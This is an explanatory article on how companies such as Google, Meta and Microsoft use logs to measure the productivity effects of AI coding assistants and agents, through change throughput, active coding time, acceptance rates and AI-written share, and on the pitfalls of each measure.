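# Measuring how AI coding tools affect developer productivity with change throughput and active coding time

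## What are change throughput and active coding time?

Developer productivity is the amount of useful software that programmers produce for the effort they put in. Beller, Orgovan and colleagues (2020) start from the textbook definition, which divides output by effort. Both are hard to measure, because software has no natural unit and much of the effort is mental. Companies now pay for AI coding tools, which use large language models to write or edit code. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reports that the running costs can reach millions of dollars a year at a large organisation. The people who approve that spending want to know whether the tools have changed productivity.

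Many companies use telemetry, the automatic records of what people do in their software tools, to measure how AI coding tools affect developer productivity. Change throughput, a proxy for output, is the number of changes a developer completes in a set period, such as a week or a month. A change is one self-contained piece of code that the developer submits for review. Active coding time, a proxy for effort, is the time logs show the developer working in coding tools, excluding idle time.

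### The life of a change

At Google and many other companies, developers prepare a change to the shared code, and at least one colleague reviews it before it is added. Google calls such a change a changelist, Meta calls it a diff, and the code-hosting site GitHub calls it a pull request.

In this invented example, a developer has to fix a sign-up form that rejects surnames containing an apostrophe. The steps below follow the procedure in Google's book *Software Engineering at Google*, but the times are made up.

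On Monday the developer reads the bug report, asks a colleague how the form works and opens the editor. The developer spends three hours editing and testing the code in a private workspace, not counting breaks for lunch and two meetings. Late in the afternoon, the developer uploads a snapshot (the new code and a description of it) to the review tool, looks it over and sends it to a reviewer. The reviewer opens it on Tuesday and leaves two comments. The developer spends twenty minutes revising the code, uploads a new snapshot and replies. This exchange can repeat several times. On Wednesday the reviewer marks the change "looks good to me", and the developer commits it to the shared codebase, which GitHub users call merging. Google also requires approval from an owner of that part of the code and from someone certified in the programming language, though one reviewer can usually give all the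 approvals.

The developer's active coding time on Monday is three hours, excluding lunch, the meetings and the chat with the colleague. Tuesday's twenty minutes are a borderline case because the developer is typing code again, but Google's researchers count them separately. *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs* (Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes coding time (writing or maintaining code) from shepherding time (dealing with review comments) and reviewing time, which here is the colleague's. Change throughput stays the same until Wednesday, when the developer's count goes up by one. The wait from Monday afternoon to Wednesday is review time, not active coding time, and a tool that helps the developer type faster on Monday doesn't shorten it.

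### Definitions in use

The Google definitions come from *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026). An IDE, or integrated development environment, is the editor in which developers write code. Changelist throughput is the number of changelists a developer submits per month. A submitted changelist has passed review and entered version control, the system that stores every version of the code. Active coding time per changelist is the time a developer spends preparing a changelist with hands on the keyboard and related activity in coding tools.

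Other companies count changes in a similar way, with their own rules about which changes qualify and which date to use. The count can change quickly. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that diffs per developer per month rose 51% in a year, and attributes more than 80% of that rise to AI agents. This is a company-wide trend with no comparison group, and the lines of code in a typical diff roughly doubled over the same year, so the count compares diffs of different sizes.

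Active coding time per change needs more care than throughput because there are two ways to calculate it. One is to divide all the coding time in a month equally among the changes finished that month. The other is to match each stretch of work to the change it went into. *What's DAT?* (Beller, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta moved from an average of the first kind to Diff Authoring Time, which ties active working time to individual diffs. The average did not distinguish easy diffs from hard ones in the same period, so it was useless for experiments that compare one diff with another. Meta had also used a third measure, the time from the start of coding to the moment the diff lands in the codebase, which includes waiting as well as work. For the apostrophe fix, it would have given about two days instead of three hours.

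### How the measures fit together

Simple arithmetic links throughput to coding time:

**changes per month = active coding hours per month ÷ active coding hours per change**

A developer who codes for 40 hours a month and needs 4 hours per change completes 10 changes. Suppose an AI tool cuts the time per change to 3.2 hours. If the developer still codes for 40 hours, they complete 12.5 changes a month. If they have only 10 changes to make, they code for 32 hours and have 8 hours left for design work, helping colleagues or time off.

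| Situation | Active coding hours | Hours per change | Changes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| With the tool, saved time spent on more changes | 40 | 3.2 | 12.5 |
| With the tool, saved time spent elsewhere | 32 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Without the tool, longer hours | 50 | 4 | 12.5 |

A manager needs two of the three quantities to know what happened. Judging by throughput alone, a manager would conclude that the tool did nothing for the developer who stayed at 10 changes, although it freed a full working day. The manager would also credit a tool for the output of the developer in the last row, who had no tool and coded for ten more hours. Hours per change is 3.2 in both rows with the tool, so a manager with only that figure couldn't tell whether the company got more changes or the developer got more time.

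The same gain can appear as different percentages depending on the measure. If coding hours stay the same, cutting the time per change by 20% raises throughput by 25%, since 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. Results from studies that report different measures can therefore look further apart than they are. In general, the ratio of new to old throughput equals the ratio of new to old coding hours divided by the ratio of new to old hours per change.

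The formula is true by definition only if the hours per change are averaged over all the coding hours. It can fail with attributed time, which may not include all of those hours. Beller and colleagues, for example, leave out editor activity that never ends up in a diff, such as an experiment the developer throws away. If 36 of the 40 hours belong to the 10 finished changes, attributed time is 3.6 hours per change, and dividing 40 by 3.6 gives 11.1 changes instead of 10. The other four hours may be waste, useful exploration, or work that the software failed to match to a change.

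The formula also doesn't predict what a developer would do with extra time. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) plots pull requests against active coding hours for 16,223 Microsoft engineers between February and December 2025. Pull requests rose with coding hours, but the curve flattened, and a week with twice the coding had fewer than twice the pull requests. So the 12.5 changes in the table rest on the assumption that the additional changes take no longer than the rest.

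Heilman and colleagues chose to measure the gain in output per hour of effort. They compared weeks with similar amounts of coding and browser time and asked whether engineers finished more pull requests in the weeks when they used the tool more. As they acknowledge, this estimate excludes any hours the tool freed, so the full benefit would be larger if engineers did save time.

Engineering Enablement's *AI and productivity* (2025), an account of a discussion among researchers from Google, Microsoft and GitHub, reports that many developers code for only about one day a week. The example's 40 hours a month is close to that, at roughly nine hours a week. Although the tool made coding 20% quicker, the 8 hours saved are a little under 5% of a working month of about 170 hours.

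### Coding assistants and coding agents

The meaning of an hour of active coding time depends on the kind of tool. A coding assistant suggests or edits code while the developer works in the editor. The familiar form is code completion, in which the tool proposes the next few words or lines and the developer accepts them or keeps typing. A coding agent carries out a programming task over many steps with little supervision. *Agentic Much?* (2026) defines it as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to pursue a goal. For example, the developer might ask for a feature and for passing tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the model then edits files, runs the tests, receives the results and tries again until it judges the task complete. The agent may also open the pull request.

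A developer using an assistant is still the driver, as *Agentic Education* (2026) puts it, while one using an agent becomes a reviewer. The distinction between assistants and agents is blurring. GitHub Copilot began as a completion tool and now has an agent mode that edits several files on its own, and the editor Cursor has changed in the same way. A product's name therefore doesn't reliably show which kind of tool people were using, and the date of a study matters a good deal. Engineers at Microsoft had had Copilot in their editors for several years when command-line agents, which developers run from a text terminal, spread through the company in early 2026. These agents were Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI.

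In the case the table describes, an assistant that works well lets the developer write the same change in less active time. An agent can break the connection between a change and the time someone spent typing it, because agents often work in the background while the developer does something else. A developer could spend five minutes writing instructions, leave the agent to work for an hour and then spend forty minutes checking the result. Active coding time for that change might be five minutes or forty-five, depending on which tools the logs cover and how they label the checking. Hours per change can still be calculated, but a fall may now mean that effort has moved from writing code to reading it. Beller and colleagues also saw a risk that early agents might at first lengthen authoring time because they were slow.

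### Why researchers turned to logs

Murphy-Hill and colleagues sort the evidence on AI tools into what developers report, how they perform on controlled tasks, and what they ship in their real work. The third kind comes from logs, which are appealing mostly because the other two kinds of evidence have weaknesses.

Asking developers is easy, and it is the only way to learn how the work feels, but their answers are an unreliable measure of speed. In a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The problem seems to extend well beyond that study. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed research on coding assistants published since 2023 and found that results based on opinion were largely positive, while objective and statistically tested results included many more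 that were neutral or negative. The review also counted 187 different markers of productivity or something close to it, and a typical study used about five, so two studies can both report an effect on "productivity" without sharing a single measure.

Controlled tasks avoid relying on opinion. Researchers give everyone the same exercise, let a random half use the tool and time them all, so they can attribute a difference between the groups to the tool. But Tabachnyk and colleagues fairly object that such tasks represent very little of a developer's working week. An exercise of an hour or two doesn't include waiting for code review, working with old code that the developer only partly remembers, or attending meetings.

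Logs cover every developer's ordinary work weeks, at little extra cost once the system exists. Google's system, InSession, uses records that dozens of the company's tools already keep, so nobody has to install tracking software on the workstations of its developers, who numbered more than 30,000 in 2020. However, researchers do not control when developers use an AI tool, and the weeks in which developers choose to use one may differ from other weeks in ways the logs do not record. Jaspan and colleagues also acknowledge that InSession cannot establish whether changes made before and after some event are of equal quality, or whether engineers like the way they now work, so they run surveys alongside it.

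The 2021 SPACE framework is the standard argument against relying on any one of these numbers. It divides developer productivity into satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. Under this framework, no single measure can capture all five, and change throughput falls under activity.

Ciera Jaspan and Collin Green of Google point out in their conference slides, *Measuring Developer Productivity*, that a company could make its developers faster by abolishing code review. Throughput would rise and review time would disappear, but this would not be progress. They recommend tracking speed, ease and quality together, and Microsoft uses the same three in its own programme, described in *EngThrive* (2026). The paper adds that productivity, unlike job performance, cannot be measured one person at a time, because it depends heavily on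 the system around them. Google and Meta both keep their log measures out of performance reviews.

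## How are changes counted, and what other log measures are used?

Two companies that report changes per developer per month may calculate the figure differently. Each has to decide whether a rejected change counts, which week a change belongs to, whose work goes into the average, and who gets credit when an agent wrote the code. Coding agents have made these decisions more important, because they open many changes that nobody merges, and some from accounts that don't belong to a person.

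### Which changes count, and in which week

A company can count changes when someone opens them for review, or only once they are merged. The first count is available sooner, but it includes changes that reviewers reject, and they reject many of those made by agents. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) starts from 11,048 closed agent pull requests in popular open-source projects, of which 4,274 (39%) had been rejected.

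Merge rates also vary between agents. Across the 33,596 agent pull requests in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), projects merged 83% of those from OpenAI's Codex but only 43% of those from GitHub Copilot's agent. These rates don't rank the agents by quality, since developers may give them different jobs. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a fairer comparison from earlier research, which found that projects merged Claude Code's pull requests less often than human pull requests from the same authors. A company that counts opened changes will therefore tend to overstate its growth as agents spread.

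A change opened on a Friday may be merged the following Wednesday, so weekly and monthly counts depend on which date is used. Google's monthly figure includes each changelist in the month the developer submits it. Heilman and colleagues assign each pull request at Microsoft to the week the engineer created it, because they want to compare output with the coding time and Copilot use that went into it.

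Dating pull requests by when they were opened makes recent weeks look unproductive, because recent pull requests have had less time to get through review. Microsoft's researchers therefore count a pull request only if it is completed within 28 days, which gives pull requests from every week the same amount of time. The last week of their study ended on 21 December 2025, so they could not have a final count for it until the middle of January. The rule also excludes slow changes. If agents submit more pull requests than reviewers can keep up with, and a change takes 35 days to merge instead of 20, it isn't counted even though it eventually ships.

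### Whose changes count

The Microsoft study covers software engineers who are not managers. The researchers dropped anyone who completed no pull requests in the 43 weeks, reasoning that they were probably working in repositories that the logs miss. They also dropped anyone who never used Copilot, who was probably using a different assistant. They excluded weeks with under ten hours of computer activity as leave, but kept working weeks with no coding.

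These rules suit a study that compares each engineer with themselves, but they would work poorly for a company-wide average, because leaving out people with no completed changes raises the average.

It is harder to decide who should get credit for an agent's work. Copilot's agent has its own bot account. It takes a task from the project's issue list and opens the pull request itself, as *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains. Developers start Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly from an editor or terminal, so the pull request can appear under the developer's name. In that case, counting pull requests by account would credit a developer who gave a task to Claude Code but not a colleague who assigned the same task to Copilot.

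Researchers look for other traces, such as a line in the commit message that names the agent as co-author. But developers can turn these traces off, as *Agentic Much?* points out, so some agent-written code will always be counted as human work. To measure what developers produce with their tools, the simplest rule is probably to credit the person who asked for the change, whichever account opened it. If companies don't apply that rule to the earlier period as well, the change in counting will look like growth in output.

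### One team, three growth rates

In this invented example, a team has ten developers. In January they open 50 changes, of which 45 merge within 28 days. By June the team has an agent with its own account. The developers open 48 changes, of which 43 merge in time, and the agent opens 32, of which 17 merge in time.

| What the team counts | January | June | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes opened | 50 | 80 | 60% |
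| All changes merged within 28 days | 45 | 60 | 33% |
| Changes merged within 28 days, from developers' accounts only | 45 | 43 | −4% |

Someone could use the same log to report 60% growth to justify paying for the agent, or a 4% fall to justify cancelling it. The middle row is the best measure of throughput here because it excludes rejected work and includes work the developers delegated.

Throughput per person also depends on how many people are counted. Suppose five designers who never used to submit code each merge one small change in June with the agent's help. The total rises from 60 to 65, but there are now 15 contributors, so the average is 4.3 changes each. That is lower than January's 4.5, even though the company finished more changes.

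### The size of a change

The number of changes is a poor guide to how much work got done, because it depends on how developers split their work. A developer who has to rename a database field, add a check to a form and write the tests can submit the same code as one change or as three. Splitting isn't necessarily an attempt to raise the count, since small changes are easier to review.

AI tools could make changes larger or smaller. In the open-source projects that *Agentic Much?* examined, the median commit (a saved step in the work) added 31 lines when an agent helped and 11 when a human worked alone, although both touched two files. But *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research that found agents' pull requests to be smaller and more localised than human ones. The two results come from different projects and use different units, since one pull request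 can contain many commits, so a company has to check its own changes rather than assume either pattern.

One way to keep split changes from inflating the count is to adjust it for lines or files. To check for splitting, Heilman and colleagues count pull requests separately by whether they touch one file, two to six, or seven or more. Adjustment works well when a developer simply divides a change into smaller ones. If a 300-line change becomes three of 100 lines, the number of changes triples but the total number of lines stays at 300.

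Line count doesn't measure difficulty. As the Microsoft researchers note, a pull request that touches several configuration files is typically easier than one that touches a single file of source code. Adjusting for lines can also introduce errors. If an assistant writes 60 lines where the developer would have written 20, the adjusted figure counts the extra 40 as output. If a tool mainly helps developers take on bigger changes, an analysis that compares only changes of the same size will make the opposite error and miss that benefit.

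Counts of changes also include repairs to earlier changes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed merged pull requests in popular open-source projects in the first half of 2025, looking for later pull requests that fixed a fault in them. Within 30 days, 3.7% of the agents' merged changes had received such a fix, compared with 2.3% of the human ones. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). In about 70% of cases the same agent wrote the fix, so a simple count includes both the faulty change and its repair in the agent's output. But the gap amounts to roughly one more fixed change in every 75, which is far too small to explain a large rise in throughput.

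### Lines, commits and keystrokes

Lines of code measure how much text went into the codebase. This is the easiest measure for AI to inflate, because a language model can produce hundreds of lines within seconds, whether or not the task needs them. Commit counts measure how often someone saved their work. Agents can commit on their own, and an agent that commits after every step will produce more commits than a developer who commits once a day.

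The estimated effect of AI tools depends very heavily on the unit counted. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026, and matched each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The estimates below are the combined effects for developers who adopted code completion, then agents that work alongside them, and then agents that work alone.

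| Unit | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files touched | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |

Every row covers the same developers and tools, but a company that reported lines of code would claim an effect many times larger than one that reported pull requests. The matching can't rule out that developers adopt these tools just as they start a busy project, but that problem affects all four rows and doesn't explain the gap between them.

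The number of characters typed, which the editor company JetBrains has studied, measures the physical work of writing. AI can lower this number, because accepting a suggestion saves keystrokes, or raise it, because developers also type instructions to the tool and correct its code. If the log also counts text that the tool inserts, the total rises without anyone typing more.

### Acceptance rate

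The acceptance rate is the proportion of an assistant's suggestions that developers accept. *Agentic Much?* cites a study of 2,000 Copilot users in which this rate was the best predictor of how productive they felt.

The acceptance rate depends on what counts as a rejection. When a developer types steadily, suggestions appear and disappear too quickly to read. Tabachnyk and colleagues count a rejection at Google only if the suggestion was visible for at least 750 milliseconds, and on that basis the acceptance rate for code completion was 45% in March 2025. Suppose a developer accepts 45 suggestions, ignores 55 that stay visible long enough to count, and types past another 100 that don't. The acceptance rate is 45% under Google's rule, but 22.5% if every suggestion counts. Acceptance rates from two companies are not comparable unless both publish their rule for counting rejections.

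A company can raise the acceptance rate by making the tool offer only the completions it is most likely to get right. Developers would then accept a higher proportion but might get less help overall. The rate also leaves out the effort of judging the suggestions. In another study that *Agentic Much?* cites, developers spent 22% of their time evaluating Copilot's suggestions and 14% writing new code. The measure was also designed for assistants, whereas an agent that edits twenty files and runs the tests doesn't offer a series of suggestions to accept or reject.

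### The share of code written by AI

Technology companies often announce what percentage of their code AI writes. Google's formula, as Tabachnyk and colleagues give it, is:

**AI-written share = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + typed characters + pasted characters)**

The character count excludes pastes of whole files and pastes of 1,000 characters or more. Over four weeks in March 2025, AI suggestions accounted for 28.7% of the characters counted, or 70.6% when all pasted text was excluded. These figures imply that about 12% of the characters counted were typed and 59% were pasted.

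Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The lower one is AI's share of all the text that entered the editor. The higher one compares AI output only with typing, so it is closer to a measure of how much keyboard work the tool has replaced. A headline figure of "70% of code" could mean either unless the denominator is given.

The AI-written share can also rise while output stays flat. If a developer needs 1,000 characters of code and the assistant supplies 700, the share is 70%, but the developer still ends up with 1,000 characters. Longer suggestions also raise the share, even when the developer later deletes most of the text, because the formula doesn't account for deletions.

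Google's engineers tried to increase the share while holding the acceptance rate steady, to avoid annoying people with poor suggestions. This is a sensible way to tune a product, but Tabachnyk and colleagues call both figures proxies and use change throughput and active coding time to measure productivity.

### Searches for information

An assistant that answers questions in the editor could shorten the time developers spend looking things up. Google measures the mean length of what it calls investigation sessions. A session begins when a developer leaves the editor and makes a first search in the company's internal sources, and ends when the developer goes back to editing code.

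The mean length of a search can be misleading. For example, a developer who makes three searches of 2 minutes and one of 14 minutes has a mean of 5 minutes. If an assistant answers the three short questions inside the editor, only the long search is left in the log. The mean rises to 14 minutes, although total search time outside the editor has fallen from 20 minutes to 14. If the assistant replaces the long search instead, the mean falls to 2 minutes, even if the developer spent 15 minutes questioning the assistant. The number of search sessions and their total length would help distinguish these cases.

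### The mix of activity

Some researchers study what developers do more or less of, instead of how much they produce. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) compared developers who narrowly qualified for free access to GitHub Copilot with those who narrowly missed it. When Copilot went on general sale in June 2022, GitHub gave it free to maintainers of highly ranked open-source projects. The ranking formula was secret, so developers just either side of the cut-off should have been similar. The study used two years of weekly records from a panel of 187,489 developers. Copilot was then a code completion tool.

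In one study, researchers sorted each developer's public GitHub actions into types. Coding included uploading commits (a "push"), starting or copying a project, and opening a pull request. Project management included handling issues and reviewing other people's pull requests. Among eligible developers, coding's share of all actions was 5.4 percentage points higher, a relative rise of 12.4%, while project management's share was 10 points lower, a relative fall of 24.9%.

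These are shares of actions, not of hours. Eastwood's MIT Sloan article, *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time*, describes them as proportions of time, but the data can't support that. Closing ten old issues takes a few minutes but counts as ten actions, while uploading a day's code counts as one.

The rise in coding came mainly from pushes, while the number of pull requests opened fell slightly. Maintainers can push code straight into their own projects without a pull request, and Hoffmann and colleagues think Copilot let them work more independently. Counting only pull requests could have made it look as if the same developers were coding less.

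The size of the shift is hard to believe, though its direction is more credible. Only about 16% of these top developers used Copilot in the first year. If they alone produced an average fall of 10 points, their project management shares would have had to drop by about 60 points each, but the typical share started at only around 40%. Either the estimate is too high or something other than Copilot use also differed at the cut-off.

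### How varied the definitions are

The measures above are a small selection. Wittig and colleagues reviewed 45 papers and reports, 27 on productivity and 18 on related outcomes such as satisfaction. They counted 187 markers after merging different names for the same thing, such as "volume of code changes" and "lines of code added".

Even time, the most common category, has no settled definition. Some researchers timed tasks directly and reported seconds, hours or percentage changes, while others asked developers to rate their speed on a scale. For pull requests, some measured the time until a colleague approved the request and others measured the time until it merged, which can be considerably later. In their review, Wittig and colleagues found one study with a significant increase in the time to review or approval, one with a significant decrease and one with no significant effect. They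 conclude that results of this kind are usually comparable only in direction, and they did not attempt to calculate an average effect.

They compared opinion with objective measurement by counting positive and negative results in the studies explicitly about productivity. Of 90 results based on developers' perceptions, 71% were positive and 7% were negative. Of 77 objective results, 55% were positive and 14% were negative. Some papers contributed several results, so the results aren't independent. Part of the difference may come from the survey questions. A developer who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" might mean that nothing changed or that the tool made things worse, and the survey records the same answer for both.

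## How is active coding time recorded, and how accurate is it?

Software tools record the times of individual events, such as a developer saving a file at 9:04 and running the tests at 9:15. Researchers have to estimate active coding time from these events, and two teams can get very different totals from the same log.

### From timestamps to hours

The software collects timestamped events from the developer's tools and puts them in order. It then groups neighbouring events into sessions, which are unbroken stretches of work. If the gap between two events exceeds an inactivity limit, the session ends and the gap doesn't count. Finally, the software assigns each session to a change and adds up the time.

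The limit is needed because most tools don't record when a developer leaves the desk. This invented log covers a little over an hour of work on one change.

| Time | Event | Minutes since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Opens a file | – |
| 9:04 | Saves the file | 4 |
| 9:11 | Saves the file | 7 |
| 9:15 | Runs the tests | 4 |
| 9:27 | Saves the file | 12 |
| 9:30 | Runs the tests | 3 |
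| 9:38 | Searches the codebase | 8 |
| 9:42 | Saves the file | 4 |
| 10:00 | Saves the file | 18 |
| 10:06 | Sends the change for review | 6 |

With a limit of 10 minutes, the log contains three sessions (9:00 to 9:15, 9:27 to 9:42, and 10:00 to 10:06) that add up to 36 minutes. With a limit of 5 minutes, only the gaps of 3 and 4 minutes count, and the total drops to 15 minutes. Neither total is obviously right, because the log would look the same whether the developer spent the 12 minutes after 9:15 puzzling over a failed test or making coffee.

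The total also depends on how many kinds of event the tools record. If this log included every scroll and keystroke, many of the gaps would be shorter and the choice of limit would matter less. Jaspan and colleagues report that after Google's researchers began logging when developers switched to and from the code review tool, measured review time rose by about two hours per engineer per week, because the logs now included reviewing they had previously missed.

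An AI tool can change the recorded coding time by changing the timing of edits and saves. For example, an assistant might write a long function at once, which the developer then reads for 12 minutes before saving. Under a 10-minute idle limit, those 12 minutes aren't counted, so the assistant appears to have saved time that the developer spent reading.

### InSession at Google

InSession, Google's system for combining logs, covers more than 100 tools, about 90 of them command-line tools. Only actions the developer starts, such as saving a file or clicking a button, can form a session. Automatic jobs that run on the developer's behalf are logged as a separate type of event.

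Many events have a label that identifies the task, such as a changelist number or the name of the workspace where the developer is editing. InSession adds an event to the current session if it happens on the same day, within 10 minutes of the last event, and has a matching label. A search of the codebase usually has no label, so InSession uses the events on either side to place it. If a developer saves a file for one change at 2:00, runs a search at 2:04 and saves another file for the same change at 2:09, the three events become one nine-minute session. If the 2:09 save is for a different change, the search could have been for either one, so InSession assigns it to neither and doesn't count the nine minutes towards any change.

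Coding time is the total length of the sessions in which the developer saves a file in a workspace. The whole session counts, including short periods of reading between saves, but a session spent only reading is not counted. Committing the code links the workspace to a changelist, so InSession can also include work done before the changelist existed in that changelist's coding time.

To check these measures, Jaspan and colleagues asked 25 Google engineers to keep a diary for a full working day, after a practice run of two to three hours. They compared the diaries with the logs using PABAK, a score that runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

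| Activity | Agreement between logs and diaries (PABAK) |
|---|---|
| Email | 0.84 |
| Reviewing code | 0.81 |
| Meetings (15 engineers) | 0.74 |
| Looking up information | 0.70 |
| Coding | 0.69 |
| Development work of any kind | 0.45 |

The researchers used email and meetings as their standard for high agreement, since these are the simplest activities to log. Coding fell just short of that standard, but they judged it acceptably accurate. They concluded that the measure of all development work needed improvement.

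A score of 0.69 still allows sizeable errors. In its usual form for two categories, PABAK is twice the proportion of agreement minus one, so 0.69 corresponds to agreement about 85% of the time on whether the engineer was coding. Over an eight-hour day, the log and the diary would disagree for about an hour and a quarter, which is a lot for someone who codes for two hours a day. Some of the errors would cancel out in the daily total, though.

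Jaspan and colleagues treat neither the diaries nor the logs as correct, because both have errors. Engineers forgot to write things down, or did two things at once, such as talking to someone while tests ran. The logs missed unscheduled meetings and tools that InSession didn't cover. The researchers also reviewed the diaries with the 13 engineers whose scores were lowest, showed them the log data and recalculated the scores after any corrections. This probably fixed some real mistakes, but it may also have biased the diaries towards the logs.

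### Diff Authoring Time at Meta

Diff Authoring Time, or DAT, combines records from the operating system, the version control software, the editor and the code review tool. The operating system records show which application is in front and whether the developer is using the mouse or keyboard. The version control records include each commit, even those a developer makes from the command line.

Beller and colleagues match time to a diff using the fact that the work in a commit must come before it. Suppose a developer edits from 10:00 to 10:40 and commits the result to diff A, then edits until 11:00 and commits to diff B. Diff A gets 40 minutes and diff B gets 20. If the developer keeps editing until 11:15 but never commits again, the last 15 minutes count toward neither diff. The software also subtracts any period without mouse or keyboard activity that lasts longer than a set limit.

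Some coding tools, such as a separate terminal or a page for querying databases, have no connection to commits. Meta assigns time spent in these tools using a rule of thumb called Anchor-DAT. If a developer uses a tool on an approved list in the few minutes before a session already matched to a diff, that time is counted toward the same diff.

Beller and colleagues describe DAT as a lower bound on the time a developer spent on the diff, because this method leaves out most uncertain time. DAT also never counts a minute twice, since a developer has only one application in front at a time.

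The accuracy check was stricter than Google's. Researchers recorded developers' screens from start to finish on about 20 diffs and compared the recordings with the computed time second by second. The computed time was within 5% of the observed time on average. Where the two differed, the researchers often found on rewatching the video that the software was right, because the developer had switched tasks too quickly for a person to follow.

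However, the team also used the recordings to adjust DAT's settings, including the inactivity limit, so the error on other diffs may be larger. Screen recordings, like logs, also miss work away from the computer. As a broader check, Meta asked developers just after they shipped a diff how long it had taken. Across 968 diffs, their estimates were slightly higher than DAT, as expected if DAT is a lower bound. DAT covers more than 95% of eligible diffs.

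### What Meta has measured with it

Meta has used DAT in more than 20 experiments and case studies. The strongest of the three that Beller and colleagues describe is an experiment on mocks, the stand-ins for real components that developers use in tests. A new kind of mock let the editor flag, as the developer typed, some errors that had previously appeared only when the tests ran. Meta converted a random half of the mocks that it could convert automatically, then compared about 10,000 diffs from three weeks in 2024 by which kind of mock they touched. Diffs with the new mocks took about 14% less authoring time. Among diffs of up to four files, the saving was 19% to 24%.

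The other two results are less certain because Meta didn't assign the tools at random. A new compiler for React, Meta's framework for building user interfaces, automated some performance optimizations that developers had been writing by hand. Diffs that relied on it took 33% less time, after adjusting for size, the developer's experience and other factors. Frameworks for sharing code between apps appeared to save more than half the authoring time, but that figure comes from comparing the time spent on actual diffs with an estimate of how long separate versions would have taken.

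None of the three is about an AI tool. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a trial at Meta that did use time logs with an AI tool, but to measure reviewing. In October and November 2024, a test group saw patches that the tool had written in response to review comments. Reviewers in that group spent 5.5% longer looking at each diff, an increase that authoring time alone would not have shown. Engineers explained that they felt they had to check the patches before accepting the change. In a second trial, Meta collapsed the patches on the reviewer's screen, and review took no longer than without them.

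DAT also guides decisions about which code to clean up. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (Mockus, Rigby and colleagues, 2025) calls it Meta's preferred metric of development speed and uses it to find files that are slow to work on. One version of the metric divides the time for each diff equally among the files it changes. If a two-hour diff changes four files, each gets 30 minutes, even if one file took nearly all the work.

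### Time in any editor at Microsoft

Heilman and colleagues use a much simpler measure. Microsoft's telemetry records active time in each application on an engineer's workstation, and they add up the weekly hours across all IDEs. They total web browser hours separately. They don't divide the hours among changes, because they only need to control for weekly effort in their statistical model.

| Measure | What counts | How it connects time to a change |
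|---|---|---|
| Google's coding time | Sessions in which the developer saves a file | Label of the workspace or changelist |
| Meta's Diff Authoring Time | Active time leading up to a commit, plus a few minutes in other coding tools | The commit that follows |
| Microsoft's coding time | Active time in any IDE | No connection; weekly total only |

Microsoft's approach avoids matching errors and includes work that the developer later abandons. But it can't show how long any one change took, and it counts time in the editor that has little to do with writing code. If a developer spends an hour reading unfamiliar code in the editor, then closes the editor without saving anything, Microsoft's measure records an hour of coding, while Google's and Meta's record none. Average coding times from the three companies are therefore not comparable.

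### Does logged time reflect focused work?

A log can show that a developer was active for an hour without showing whether they were concentrating. In *Using Logs Data to Identify When Software Engineers Experience Flow*, Brown, D’Angelo and colleagues (2023) tried to use Google's logs to identify flow, the enjoyable state of being absorbed in a task. In a pilot study, engineers described similar activities as flow when they went well and as something else when they were frustrating, so the researchers instead measured focused work, which may or may not include flow.

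They reasoned that a focused developer does related things one after another, such as editing code, reading its documentation and building it. To decide which actions are related, they used Word2Vec, a model that normally learns which words appear in similar contexts. Here the "words" were actions in particular tools, and the "sentences" were about 12 million work sessions from some 59,000 engineers. The model places actions that tend to occur together close to each other. The focus score for a period is the average distance between its actions, with more weight for those that took longer:

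**focus score = sum of (time on action 1 × time on action 2 × distance between them) ÷ sum of (time on action 1 × time on action 2)**

Both sums run over every pair of actions in the period. A score near zero means the actions were closely related, and consecutive periods with low scores form a focus session.

Fifty-one developers then kept diaries covering 97 working days and ticked a box beside each activity in which they felt focused or in flow. The median agreement with the diaries was 0.71 on the PABAK scale. The researchers chose the best of 480 combinations of settings tested on these same diaries, so agreement with new diaries would probably be a little lower. Simpler rules did far worse. For example, treating any session longer than 88 minutes as focused scored only 0.17, which suggests that a long stretch of logged activity is poor evidence of concentration.

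The measure performed less well over longer periods. Google's quarterly surveys ask engineers how often they reach a high level of focus or flow during development. Among 13,383 engineers surveyed between late 2021 and mid-2022, the number of focus sessions weakly predicted the answers, but the number of hours in those sessions didn't. In a quarter, 100 more sessions were associated with an answer about 0.1 points higher on a five-point scale. Brown and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference between sessions and hours: the question asks how often people focus, not for how long, and people absorbed in a task tend to lose track of time.

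### What the logs leave out

If a developer spends an hour at a whiteboard working out why a form fails, then fixes it in ten minutes, the log records only the ten minutes of coding. It also misses design conversations in the corridor and reading on devices or websites the company doesn't track. Beller and colleagues accept that time away from the computer will always be hard to capture.

These omissions have little effect on a comparison if the share of work they leave out stays constant. If the log captures 80% of the work on each change both before and after the company adopts a tool, a 10% fall in logged time still means a 10% fall in actual time.

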